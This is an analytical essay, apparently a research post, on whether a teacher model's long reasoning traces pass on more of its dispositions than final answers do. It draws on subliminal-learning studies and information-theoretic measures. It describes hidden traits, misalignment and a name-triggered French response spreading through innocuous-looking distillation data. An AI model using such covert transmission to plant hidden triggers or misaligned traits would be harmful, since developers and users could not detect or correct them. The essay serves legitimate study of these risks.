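# Do long reasoning traces pass on more of a teacher model's dispositions than final answers do? The argument from information content

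## The argument, and the ways a student can be trained on a teacher

Distillation means training one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to move skills from a large model into a smaller or cheaper one. The student can also pick up dispositions that nobody meant to pass on, such as the teacher's preferences, biases, habits, or a response it gives only when some trigger appears. A disposition is a tendency in how a model behaves, as distinct from a skill it has or a fact it knows. Much distillation data now includes the long reasoning traces that models write before they answer. According to one argument, these traces must pass on far more of the teacher's dispositions than the answers do, because they are so much longer.

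### What a student sees of its teacher

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the model computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The result is the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from it and adds that token to the text, and the model then computes a fresh distribution for the next position. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a prompt reading "The capital of France is", after which the model produces "Paris" and then, taking "Paris" into account, a full stop. For a prompt $x$ and an output of $n$ tokens, the teacher's probability of the whole output is a product of the single steps:

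$$p_T(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_T(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The finished text records only which token the teacher sampled at each step, not how likely that token was or what the alternatives were.

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace while working towards an answer, then a final answer that states the result. The trace can be much longer than the final answer. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) dealt with traces of roughly 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on four problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition in which each answer is a whole number between 0 and 999. The gap is smaller when the user asks for advice or a program, because the final answer may then run to hundreds of tokens.

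A developer who holds such outputs can delete the traces and train the student on questions and final answers alone, or can leave the traces in. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) built exactly this pair of datasets from one set of responses, which is a clean way to compare the two, since the same draws from the same teacher lie behind both. Either way the method is sequence-level distillation: the student learns by ordinary next-token prediction on text that the teacher wrote. Its loss at position $t$ is

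$$-\log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $p_S$ stands for the student's probabilities. The less likely the student thought the teacher's token, the larger the loss.

With access to the teacher's probabilities, the developer can use logit-level distillation instead. The loss at each position becomes

$$-\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\,\log p_S(v \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

with $v$ running over the whole vocabulary, so that every position gives the student a target for every token. Some developers keep only the top of the list; Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company of that name, points out that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the same objective. Sampling adds noise but does not change what the student is aiming at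 on average.

Even so, most reasoning distillation uses sampled text. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons: owners of proprietary models often withhold the logits, and models from different families split text into different tokens, so their distributions cannot be compared directly.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only grades it. Thinking Machines grades each token by subtracting the student's log-probability for it from the teacher's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compares the two models over the full vocabulary at each position. The teacher writes no trace, so the choice between traces and answers applies to the student's own text.

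### Subliminal learning

A reasoning trace about algebra might pass on an unrelated disposition, such as a fondness for owls. The reason to think so is subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's disposition from text that has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues introduced the standard experiment, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes. The experimenters tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and fine-tune a student on the lists, which never mention cats. The student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too, and even begins replies with "Purrfect!" In its own summary of the work, Anthropic reports the same effect when the student trains on code or reasoning traces, and when the disposition is misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues extended the experiment to a triggered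 response. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They trained a student on the teacher's top-32 probabilities on number lists, which contained no names or French, and it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. Teacher and student usually share a base model in these experiments, but Tang and colleagues found transfer without a shared one, though it was usually weaker. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* calls the effect unsurprising when the student trains on the full next-token distribution and puzzling when it trains only on sampled tokens, which is the usual situation with traces.

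### Four premises and a conclusion

If number lists can carry a disposition, a long trace offers a great deal of room for one. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Exposure. A trace shows the student thousands of draws from the teacher's next-token distributions, and a final answer shows a few.
2. Information. More draws say more about those distributions.
3. Relevance. The teacher's dispositions alter its distributions in the text that the student sees, even where the subject is unrelated.
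4. Absorption. A student that learns by imitation takes up whatever the text exposes about the teacher.

Therefore each trace transmits more of the teacher's dispositions than each final answer.

Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form, and the four premises are a reconstruction. The closest published arguments are about the amount of training signal. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) holds that supervised learning "arguably" provides a number of bits per episode on the order of the number of tokens, while reinforcement learning, with one score per attempt, provides a constant number. At one bit per attempt, a reinforcement learning run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each provides about 320,000 bits. *On-Policy Distillation* repeats the claim for distillation, which "teaches $O(N)$ bits per episode" of $N$ tokens. Strictly, $O(N)$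 means only that the number of bits grows no faster than in proportion to length, and it could grow much more slowly. Both posts make comparisons with reinforcement learning, and neither compares traces with answers or applies the bit count to dispositions, although *On-Policy Distillation* separately remarks that a student can pick up its teacher's style and confidence without necessarily picking up its factual accuracy. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) restates the intuition that a loss on every token provides information from every token, and says that the resulting ratio holds "in a naive sense".

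Other work on model behaviour comes close to this argument. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* suggests that companies may pass behaviours from one model to the next when they keep the answers or reasoning traces of successful runs and mix them into later training data, but it does not claim that traces pass on more than answers do. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) divides the process into emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour. These steps resemble the argument's premises but do not include the claim about length.

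The idea of counting information per example goes back at least to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, they trained small image and speech classifiers on a large model's class probabilities, called soft targets, and observed that soft targets with high entropy "provide much more information per training case than hard targets". (Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a distribution is; a hard target is the bare label.) For a picture labelled "BMW", the probabilities also show that the large model is much more likely to mistake the car for a garbage truck than for a carrot. In one experiment, they removed every handwritten 3 from the small model's training set. After they corrected one bias term, the small model recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, though it had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large model assigned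 to images of other digits.

Training on soft targets only partly resembles the trace argument. Hinton and colleagues kept the number of cases fixed and put more information in each one. A longer trace provides more samples from the teacher, but each is still a single token without its probabilities. Their condition about entropy still applies. When the large model is almost certain, its soft target is almost the same as the label, and a token that any competent model would have written at that point likewise reveals little about this particular teacher. They also noticed that some of the valuable information was in the ratios between very small probabilities, where it had "very little influence" on the training loss, so they raised the softmax temperature to give it more influence. Their 2015 work therefore already separated what a target contains from what a student learns from it, as premises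 2 and 4 do here.

Exposure is the safest of the four because it is close to counting. It is even stronger than it looks for bare answers. According to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap*, the usual recipe keeps only responses whose final answer matches the reference. If that answer is just a number, an answers-only dataset would be the same for every teacher, except for which questions survived the filter.

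The information premise is true in a weak sense, because deleting the trace from an example cannot add evidence about who wrote it. But the argument usually relies on a stronger claim, that thousands of times more tokens bring thousands of times more evidence. This is true only if later tokens keep adding evidence about the disposition in question. One can measure that evidence as the KL divergence between the teacher's text with the disposition and its text without it.

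Relevance is harder to assume, because a stronger disposition does not necessarily leave a stronger mark on unrelated text. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. When the statements of preference came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased, but the student acquired substantially less of the preference.

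A student may also fail to absorb much of what a teacher passes on. Tang and colleagues compared saved stages of a model's pretraining and found that some made effective teachers but weak students. A student may also absorb something slightly different from what the teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher whose hidden instruction read "My favorite color is emerald" could raise the student's log-probability for green more than for emerald.

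### Per example, per token, per training run

The conclusion is about single training examples, one trace compared with one answer. It does not follow that traces transmit more per token or over a whole training run.

Suppose, for illustration, that a trace of 10,000 tokens contains ten units of evidence about a disposition, and a written answer of 200 tokens contains one. The trace then contains ten times as much evidence per example, but only a fifth as much per token. Which format supplies more evidence over a training run depends on whether the developer fixes the number of questions or the number of tokens. With 10,000 questions, the traces supply 100,000 units and the answers 10,000. With a fixed total of two million tokens, the developer can train on 200 traces, which supply 2,000 units, or 10,000 answers, which supply 10,000. The essay *bits per sample* makes a similar distinction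 when comparing reinforcement learning with supervised learning. It expresses bits per unit of computation as samples per unit of computation times bits per sample. Longer traces may raise the bits per sample, but they lower the number of samples per unit of computation, because the student has to process every token.

Some evidence suggests that tokens differ greatly in how much of a teacher's disposition they pass on, at least in number lists. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that transfer depends on a small set of "divergence tokens", rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and that excluding these positions from the loss mostly removes the transfer. If reasoning traces behave the same way, longer traces increase transfer only to the extent that they contain more of these positions.

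Over a whole training run, the student may also reach a point where more evidence changes little. In the on-policy experiments of Tang and colleagues, a few hundred distinct texts, each reused several times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 distinct texts did. Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities, so the number may not hold for sampled traces. Kim and Choi's result is a bigger problem for bit-counting. They trained students by reinforcement learning, with a judge model scoring each list the student wrote, and the judge's trait passed to the student through the scores. One score per list is the kind of signal that Thinking Machines rates in its posts as least informative per episode, but over enough episodes it still carried a trait.

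## How much a sampled trace reveals about one disposition

A trace of several thousand tokens contains several thousand random draws, but a draw can be random and still be unrelated to the disposition that a student might pick up. Testing the premises about information and relevance therefore requires a measure of evidence about a single disposition. Entropy, which Hinton and colleagues used to explain why soft targets are so informative, is not such a measure because it only captures how unpredictable the draws are.

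### Entropy is not evidence

A toss of a fair coin has one bit of entropy. Suppose Alice and Bob both own fair coins, and one of them hands over a record of a thousand tosses. The record has a thousand bits of entropy but contains no evidence about who made it, because either would produce any given record with the same probability. If Bob's coin instead lands heads 60% of the time, each of his tosses has slightly less entropy, about 0.97 bits, but a thousand of them would identify him almost beyond doubt.

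The KL divergence separates these two cases. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

which is the average log-likelihood ratio when the samples come from $P$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Two fair coins have a divergence of zero. Bob's bent coin has a divergence of about 0.02 nats per toss from Alice's fair one, so a thousand tosses give 20 nats on average, or odds of several hundred million to one.

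Tang and colleagues found the same separation in a language model, using lists of numbers. They worked mainly with variants of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Across eleven variants, teachers whose lists began with less varied numbers, and so carried fewer bits per number, tended to pass on a preference for dogs more strongly (the rank correlation between entropy and transfer was −0.77).

The effect depended on which numbers the teacher favoured, though, not just on low entropy. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists by drawing numbers at the frequencies with which a biased teacher had used them, and students trained on these lists acquired a good part of the preference. They then shuffled the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, so that if the teacher had favoured 347, the new lists might favour 512 to the same degree. This left the entropy unchanged, but in five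 of six comparisons transfer fell to nearly the level of control students, who had trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

### The preference gap

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, apply the log-likelihood ratio to a teacher's text and call the result the preference gap. Their teachers get a disposition from a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the conversation, such as one that begins "You love owls". The teacher writes a text $y$ in reply to a request $x$. The experimenters then compute the log-probability that the same model assigns to the finished text under the biased prompt, and subtract its average log-probability under $K$ neutral prompts:

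$$G(y)=\log P_1(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P_{0,k}(y\mid x)$$

Here $P_1$ is the teacher with the disposition and $P_{0,k}$ is the same model under the $k$-th neutral prompt. With a single neutral prompt, $G$ is the log-likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, a reader who began with even odds between the two versions of the teacher should, after reading $y$, hold odds of $e^{G(y)}$ to 1 in favour of the disposition.

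Their Proposition 1 gives the expected value of the gap when the biased teacher writes the text. The proof takes two lines. Write the expectation as a sum over all possible texts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_1}[G(y)]=\sum_y P_1(y\mid x)\left[\log P_1(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log P_{0,k}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The first logarithm does not depend on $k$, so it can move inside the average over neutral prompts, where it pairs up with each of the others:

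$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_1}[G(y)]=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_y P_1(y\mid x)\log\frac{P_1(y\mid x)}{P_{0,k}(y\mid x)}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}D(P_{1}\,\|\,P_{0,k})\;\ge\;0$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So if the disposition changes the teacher's output distribution for a given request at all, the teacher's samples favour the disposition on average. This holds for number lists, traces and answers. The proposition doesn't determine the size of that average, which depends on the disposition, the request and the format.

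A single text can be evidence against the teacher's disposition, even when the average text is evidence for it. When Liu and colleagues had an owl-loving Qwen2.5-7B (an open model from Alibaba) write 40,000 number lists, the mean gap was +0.006 nats per token, but a quarter of the lists had a gap of −0.004 or lower. The meaning of the gap also depends on the choice of neutral prompts. For owls, the "neutral" prompts declared a love of cats, dogs, tigers or whales, so the gap measured evidence for owls over another favourite animal, not over having no favourite. The identity applies to unfiltered samples from the teacher. If a developer keeps only the responses with a correct answer, their average gap could be higher or lower.

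Within one format, the gap is a rough guide to transfer. Liu and colleagues sorted number lists by their gap per token for owls, cut them into six equal groups of 10,000 and trained one Qwen student on each. The students trained on the top two groups named owls as their favourite animal about 16% of the time, and the other four did so less than 1% of the time. A teacher that liked cats had written all of the lists. By chance, some of them were more probable for a teacher that loved owls, and training on those lists was enough to pass on a preference that the actual teacher did not have. The ordering was much weaker when Llama-3.1-8B was both teacher and student.

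### Adding up the evidence token by token

The probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence between two versions of the teacher splits into one term per position (the chain rule for KL divergence):

$$D(P_1\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P_1}\Big[D\big(P_1(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

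Here $P_0$ is the teacher under one neutral prompt, $y_{<t}$ is everything before position $t$, and $n$ is the maximum length. Positions after the end of a shorter text contribute zero. No term is negative, so on average a full text contains at least as much evidence as its opening.

At a made-up rate of 0.001 nats per token, the two versions of the teacher are almost impossible to tell apart at any one position. But a 3,000-token trace gives 3 nats on average, which turns even odds into about 20 to 1. A five-token answer gives 0.005 nats, which turns even odds into 1.005 to 1. It takes 600 such answers to match the trace, and they also contain 3,000 tokens, so the two formats are equally informative per token. Individual traces vary around the 3-nat average. If the 3 nats come from many small, roughly independent contributions, the total has a variance of about twice its mean, and around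 one trace in nine would favour the wrong conclusion.

Now let the disposition be a liking for some brand, and let the user ask which product to buy. The teacher names the brand in its answer 90% of the time, and without the disposition it would do so 10% of the time. When the brand appears, the log-likelihood ratio is $\log 9$, or about 2.20 nats. When it does not, the ratio is −2.20. The average is

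$$0.9\times 2.20-0.1\times 2.20\approx 1.76\ \text{nats}$$

from a single token (if the brand's name is one token long). At 0.001 nats per token, a trace would need about 1,760 tokens to provide that much, and two such answers to separate questions provide more than the whole 3,000-token trace. Which format contains more evidence therefore depends on whether the disposition acts on the answer directly or only tilts everything the teacher writes by a little.

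The measured gaps vary just as widely. In number lists by owl-loving teachers, Liu and colleagues found mean gaps of +0.006 nats per token for Qwen, +0.011 for Llama and +0.107 for Google's Gemma-3-12B. With a system prompt that told the model to be evil and misaligned, the means were +0.092, +0.059 and +0.584, in the same order. The Qwen lists averaged about 39 tokens, so one list gives roughly 0.23 nats for the owl-loving teacher and roughly 3.6 nats for the "evil" one. The "evil" list gives more than the imaginary trace, though it is about one seventy-fifth as long.

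They also tried five other formats with the owl-loving Qwen teacher, and for each trained students on the 10,000 texts with the highest gap per token. Before training, the model named owls 1.1% of the time.

| Format | Mean gap per token (nats) | Students naming owls after training |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up symbols in JSON | +0.117 | 9.4% |
| Made-up symbols in CSV | +0.107 | 3.9% |
| Python expressions | +0.144 | 0.7% |
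| Real code | +0.012 | 0.4% |
| Mathematical solutions | +0.002 | 18.7% |

Of these formats, the mathematical solutions are the closest to a reasoning trace, and their gap per token is tiny, even though these were the top-ranked texts. (The top quarter of Qwen's number lists had a mean of +0.027.) So a rate of around 0.001 is plausible for mathematical text. But formats with a larger gap per token don't always pass on more of a disposition. The solutions passed on the most, while the Python expressions had the largest gap and passed on nothing. This may be partly because a long solution can have a sizeable total gap even when the gap per token is tiny.

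### What the trace adds to the answer

The chain rule works in any order, so one can also start with the answer. For a trace $z$ and an answer $a$,

$$D\big(P_1(z,a)\,\|\,P_0(z,a)\big)=D\big(P_1(a)\,\|\,P_0(a)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P_1}\Big[D\big(P_1(z\mid a)\,\|\,P_0(z\mid a)\big)\Big]$$

Because the last term cannot be negative, the trace and answer together contain, on average, at least as much evidence about a disposition as the same answer alone. This theorem requires no assumption about how language models work or what the disposition is. It establishes the weak form of the information premise but does not show how large the gain is.

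The gain from the trace can be zero. Suppose the teacher's liking for a brand affects which brand it recommends, but not the words it uses to argue for any given brand. Then the trace and answer together contain 1.76 nats, the same as the answer alone.

The developer could not make the data safe by deleting the trace, because the answer alone gives the same evidence about the teacher's disposition. Measuring that evidence token by token, in the order of writing, would hide this. The brand is chosen early in the trace, so the 1.76 nats would be counted there. After that point both versions of the teacher would name the same brand in the answer, so the answer's own token would score about zero. With the trace deleted, the answer is no longer predictable, and it contains the full 1.76 nats.

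There is also a ceiling on how much any text can reveal about a yes-or-no disposition. Let the teacher have the disposition with probability one half. The mutual information between the disposition and the text is the average amount by which reading the text reduces the reader's uncertainty, and it equals

$$I=\tfrac12 D(P_1\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(P_0\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P_1+P_0)$$

The mixture $M$ gives every text at least half the probability that $P_1$ gives it, so the ratio $P_1/M$ is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most one bit. The same is true for $P_0$. A trace or dataset of any size can therefore supply at most one bit about whether the teacher has the disposition. If the question is which of 64 animals the teacher prefers, the limit is six bits.

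The log-odds have no such ceiling. At 3 nats, the odds are 20 to 1 and the reader has about 0.28 bits of uncertainty left. Another 3,000 tokens at the same rate raise the odds to about 400 to 1 but remove only another 0.25 bits. Thinking Machines estimates that the information in an episode is on the order of its number of tokens, so nearly all of those bits in a long trace must concern something other than any one disposition. This does not limit how much a student picks up, since training works on log-probabilities and the gaps can keep adding up across updates. But the number of bits per token does not measure the amount of evidence about owls.

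The theorem also applies only to the *same* answer with and without its trace. The two datasets in *Conditional misalignment* meet that condition, because one is the other with the traces deleted. A developer who wants short training examples may instead have the teacher answer without reasoning, and those answers come from a different distribution. Suppose the teacher names its favoured brand 90% of the time when it answers immediately, but reasoning makes it more even-handed, so that it names the brand 55% of the time with the liking and 45% without. The answer after reasoning then gives 0.02 nats, compared with 1.76 for the immediate answer. The trace might supply the other 1.74 nats, but this isn't guaranteed. Reasoning could as easily have the opposite effect and strengthen the teacher's preference for the brand.

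### Most tokens in a trace leave little room for a disposition

The argument so far assumes a constant rate per token, which is very unlikely to hold in real traces. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, on AIME problems and recorded the entropy of the next-token distribution at more than a million positions. The entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of positions. In nats, 0.01 is roughly the entropy of a choice between one token at 99.9% and another at 0.1%. Only a fifth of positions had an entropy above 0.672.

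The nearly certain tokens were mostly word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. The uncertain ones were words such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in different directions. Wang and colleagues call these forking tokens. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*. They sorted 45.9 million tokens from three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models on seven datasets by entropy. The lowest 60% contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, and a small number of transition words contributed most of it.

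A token position with low entropy can still carry evidence of a disposition. If the teacher would write "owl" with 99% probability with the disposition and "cat" with 99% probability without it, both distributions have very little entropy, but the divergence between them is about 4.5 nats. However, a liking for owls probably wouldn't change the second half of a word or the closing bracket of a formula. At such positions, both versions of the teacher give almost all their probability to the same token, so the position's term in the chain rule is close to zero.

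High entropy makes evidence about a disposition possible but doesn't guarantee it, as in the fair-coin example. A teacher may choose between "wait" and "so" with the same probabilities whether or not it likes owls, but a habit of double-checking its work would change those probabilities. Traces are therefore likely to contain much more evidence about how a teacher reasons than about its unrelated tastes.

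A result from Wang and colleagues suggests that training changes a model mainly at the forks, where the next token is least certain. They trained Qwen3-14B's base model by reinforcement learning on verifiable problems. After training, the 20% of positions with the highest entropy overlapped by 86.67% with the 20% that the original model would have picked out, and the entropy had changed mostly at those positions. The model was trained for correct answers, so this is only indirect evidence about dispositions. If dispositions behave similarly, a 3,000-token trace has about 600 positions where they could show. That is still far more than a five-token answer has, but the ratio of lengths overstates the ratio of opportunities unless the answer is as predictable as the trace.

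### A handful of tokens can hold most of the gap

Researchers have directly measured where a preference gap lies within number lists. These measurements build on the finding that transfer depends on divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different biases would produce different tokens. Liu and colleagues report that in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, transfer still occurred when the student's loss covered only these positions.

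Liu and colleagues asked whether the preference gap is concentrated in the same way. They took about 7,400 lists from the "evil" Qwen teacher and about 7,300 from the owl-loving one, and split each list's gap into one part per token. They scored the lists with two paraphrases of the biased prompt to avoid relying on the exact wording that had produced them. On average, the five tokens with the largest parts, positive or negative, made up 71% of a list's total absolute gap for the "evil" teacher and 67% for the owl-loving one.

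Five of the 39 tokens, about 13% of the list, hold 71% of the absolute gap. Picking the largest values after the fact always inflates their share, but if the tokens' contributions to the gap followed a bell curve centred on zero, the top five would hold only about 31%. Selection alone therefore doesn't explain the concentration. Some of those large contributions may point away from the disposition, however, so the five tokens do not necessarily hold 71% of the net evidence.

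How much more evidence a longer text provides depends on how often such tokens recur. If every stretch of 39 tokens contained a few, the evidence would still grow in proportion to length, but in jumps. If they occur mainly where the teacher makes an early choice that shapes the rest, a text ten times as long might contain hardly any more of them. Liu and colleagues measured short lists, so their result does not favour either possibility for traces.

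### Repeated draws of the same bias

Length helps the most when every token is an independent sample of the same bias, as with Bob's bent coin, where $n$ tosses give exactly $n$ times the evidence of one. It helps the least when later tokens only repeat an earlier choice. If a trace settles on a brand in its first paragraph, even a teacher without the liking would keep mentioning that brand, because the trace is now about it, so twenty more mentions add almost no evidence. The chain rule covers both cases because each term compares the two versions of the teacher *given* everything written so far.

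Tang and colleagues tested how closely number lists resemble the coin. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's 10,000 lists. Then they took lists written by the unbiased model, kept the prompts and lengths, and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. Each number in the resulting lists was independent of the prompt, its position and the other numbers. If the bias lay in sequences or in responses to particular prompts, students should not have learned it from these lists.

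Across four animals and three variants of Pythia, the artificial lists produced between 40% and 92% as much transfer as the teacher's real lists. For dogs in the original Pythia-160M, students gave "dog" an average probability of 73% after training on the real lists, 46% after the artificial ones and 1% after the unbiased model's own lists. In four OLMo models with about a billion parameters each, with elephants as the preference, the artificial lists produced only 5% to 36% as much transfer as the real ones. Frequencies seemed to carry even less of the signal in earlier experiments on larger, instruction-tuned models, where Cloud and colleagues and *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* shuffled the teacher's numbers across its responses and most of the transfer disappeared. A bias in frequencies alone can therefore transmit much of a preference, but the share of the signal it carries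 varies from model to model.

The Pythia percentages somewhat overstate how well the artificial lists work, because those lists were longer than the real ones. At the final stage of pretraining, the artificial lists contained about ten numbers, while the teachers' real lists averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 because fine-tuning had taught these teachers to stop early. When Tang and colleagues cut the artificial lists for dogs to one number each, the share of transfer fell from 62% to 29%.

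The shortened lists also test the effect of length. Lists with one, three and about ten independent draws produced 29%, 49% and 62% of the real lists' transfer. At a slightly earlier checkpoint of the same model, the shares were 63%, 85% and 101%. Ten times as many draws carry ten times the evidence, but they gave about twice the transfer or less. In six comparisons at the final checkpoint, going from one number to three always increased transfer, but going from three to ten did not do so consistently. This is unsurprising, because ten thousand one-number lists already give the student 10,000 draws from the teacher's frequency table, and longer lists give a more precise estimate of the same table. Transfer is also measured here as a change in probability, so it need not grow in proportion to the evidence.

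Other results on length in the same work are harder to interpret. Among 102 Pythia teachers with a preference for dogs, those that wrote longer lists passed on much less of that preference (a rank correlation of −0.875). But Tang and colleagues trace the differences in length largely to the fine-tuning examples, which ended right after the animal's name and so taught the teachers to stop. Teachers that still wrote long lists had usually changed less overall. Comparing these teachers therefore doesn't show what would happen if the same teacher wrote more.

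Later numbers also seem to have contained a weaker signal than first ones. For teachers that wrote longer lists, Tang and colleagues built a second set of artificial lists from the frequencies of numbers at all positions. At two late saved stages, these lists kept 32% and 22% of the transfer, while lists built from first numbers alone kept 41% and 46%. One would expect the reverse if every additional number were as revealing as the first, though each figure rests on a single training seed per teacher.

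Padding produced the most awkward result for the argument from length. In some lists, Tang and colleagues replaced only the first number with a draw at the teacher's frequencies and kept the unbiased model's other nine. Those nine numbers have the same distribution whatever the teacher prefers, so the list contains exactly as much evidence of the teacher's preference as its first number alone. But in all six comparisons the padded list transferred less than the single number, presumably because the student also trained on the unbiased numbers. Under the theorem about traces and answers, adding text cannot reduce the evidence, but here it reduced transfer. The same could happen with a trace that has a few revealing tokens among thousands of uninformative ones.

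In some ways, number lists suit the argument better than reasoning traces do. Nearly every number is a free choice, so a bias in frequencies can show up repeatedly. In a trace, the problem determines long stretches of the text, and the remaining choices depend heavily on one another. But unlike a number list, a trace can contain comparisons of options, expressions of doubt, chosen examples and explicit preferences, and a single sentence of that sort may contain more evidence about a disposition than any quantity of digits.

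## What sampled tokens leave out that the teacher's probabilities show

Each token in a trace is a single draw from a distribution that the student never sees. Logit-level distillation gives the student that distribution. With Pythia-160M as the teacher, the student receives 50,304 probabilities at every position instead of one token. Probabilities expose far more about the teacher relative to samples than a trace does relative to an answer, so comparing students trained on each tests the absorption premise. If a student takes up whatever its training data expose about the teacher, students trained on probabilities should acquire more of every disposition than students trained on samples.

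### The same gradient on average

With $h$ standing for the prompt and the text before some position, the logit-level and sampled-token losses there are

$$L_{\text{full}}(h)=-\sum_v p_T(v\mid h)\,\log p_S(v\mid h),\qquad L_{\text{sample}}(h,y)=-\log p_S(y\mid h)$$

where $y$ is the token that the teacher drew from $p_T(\cdot\mid h)$. Training moves the student's weights $\theta$ against the gradient of the loss. Averaging the gradient of the sampled loss over all the tokens that the teacher might have drawn gives

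$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\big[\nabla_\theta L_{\text{sample}}(h,y)\big]=-\sum_y p_T(y\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_S(y\mid h)=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{full}}(h)$$

In the last step, the gradient can move outside the sum because the teacher's probabilities do not depend on the student's weights. The same is true at every position, and so for the whole trace. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the corresponding fact about complete outputs, that fine-tuning on a teacher's samples minimises the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's.

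On average, then, a student learns nothing from the teacher's probabilities that it wouldn't learn from samples. This holds only if the samples come from the teacher's unaltered distribution. If the developer samples at a lower temperature or keeps only the correct answers, the average gradient points towards a different target. Training on only the teacher's top 32 probabilities also changes the target.

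What differs is the noise. Consider the gradient with respect to the student's raw score for one token $v$. Under the full loss it is $p_S(v)-p_T(v)$. Under the sampled loss it is $p_S(v)-1$ if the teacher drew $v$, and $p_S(v)$ if it drew anything else. The sampled version has variance $p_T(v)(1-p_T(v))$, and over the whole vocabulary this adds up to

$$\sum_v p_T(v)\big(1-p_T(v)\big)=1-\sum_v p_T(v)^2$$

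If the teacher gives one token a probability of 99.9%, the total variance from sampling is about 0.002, and the sampled token is almost as good as the full distribution. Wang and colleagues found that the model was nearly certain of the next token at about half the positions in the traces they measured. If the teacher is choosing evenly among five tokens, the total variance is 0.8. Sampling noise is therefore greatest where the teacher has several plausible next tokens, which is also where a disposition can most affect its choice.

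Sampling noise averages out over independent draws from the same distribution, but a trace rarely contains two such draws because nearly every prefix occurs only once. The noise can therefore cancel only across positions that affect the student's weights in similar ways. Further passes over the same traces don't reduce it, since they repeat the same draws. A large enough student trained for long enough on a finite set of samples will eventually give each sampled token a probability near 1, whereas the loss against the teacher's full probabilities is lowest when the student matches the teacher's distribution. Statistical theory puts bounds on how fast the error from learning on whole sequences falls, but the equality of gradients doesn't determine how much data is enough.

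### A token that becomes ten times likelier

Suppose a disposition raises the teacher's probability for some word from 0.0001 to 0.001 at every position, and the student starts out at 0.0001. The logits show the tenfold rise at the first position. A sampled trace of 3,000 tokens would contain the word 3 times on average with the disposition and 0.3 times without it. The word has a 5% chance of never appearing in a trace from a teacher with the disposition, and a 26% chance of appearing at least once in a trace from a teacher without it.

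This trace's 3,000 positions would still give a reader who knew which word to watch 4.2 nats of evidence on average, or odds of about 67 to 1. But the student does not know which word that is. If the vocabulary contains a thousand other words with a probability of 0.0001 each, three or four of them will appear at least three times by chance, and the student's loss counts these chance appearances the same way as the real change.

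When the student trains on the teacher's full distribution, the gradient on the word's raw score is $0.0001-0.001=-0.0009$ at every position. When it trains on sampled tokens, the gradient is +0.0001 at 999 positions in a thousand and −0.9999 at the remaining one, which still averages to −0.0009. The standard deviation at a single position is about 0.032, or 35 times the size of the average, so the student needs about 1,200 positions before the noise in the mean gradient is no larger than the signal.

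Even with the full distribution, −0.0009 is a weak training signal. Hinton and colleagues addressed this problem by raising the softmax temperature. The logits show the change, but the student may not learn much from it.

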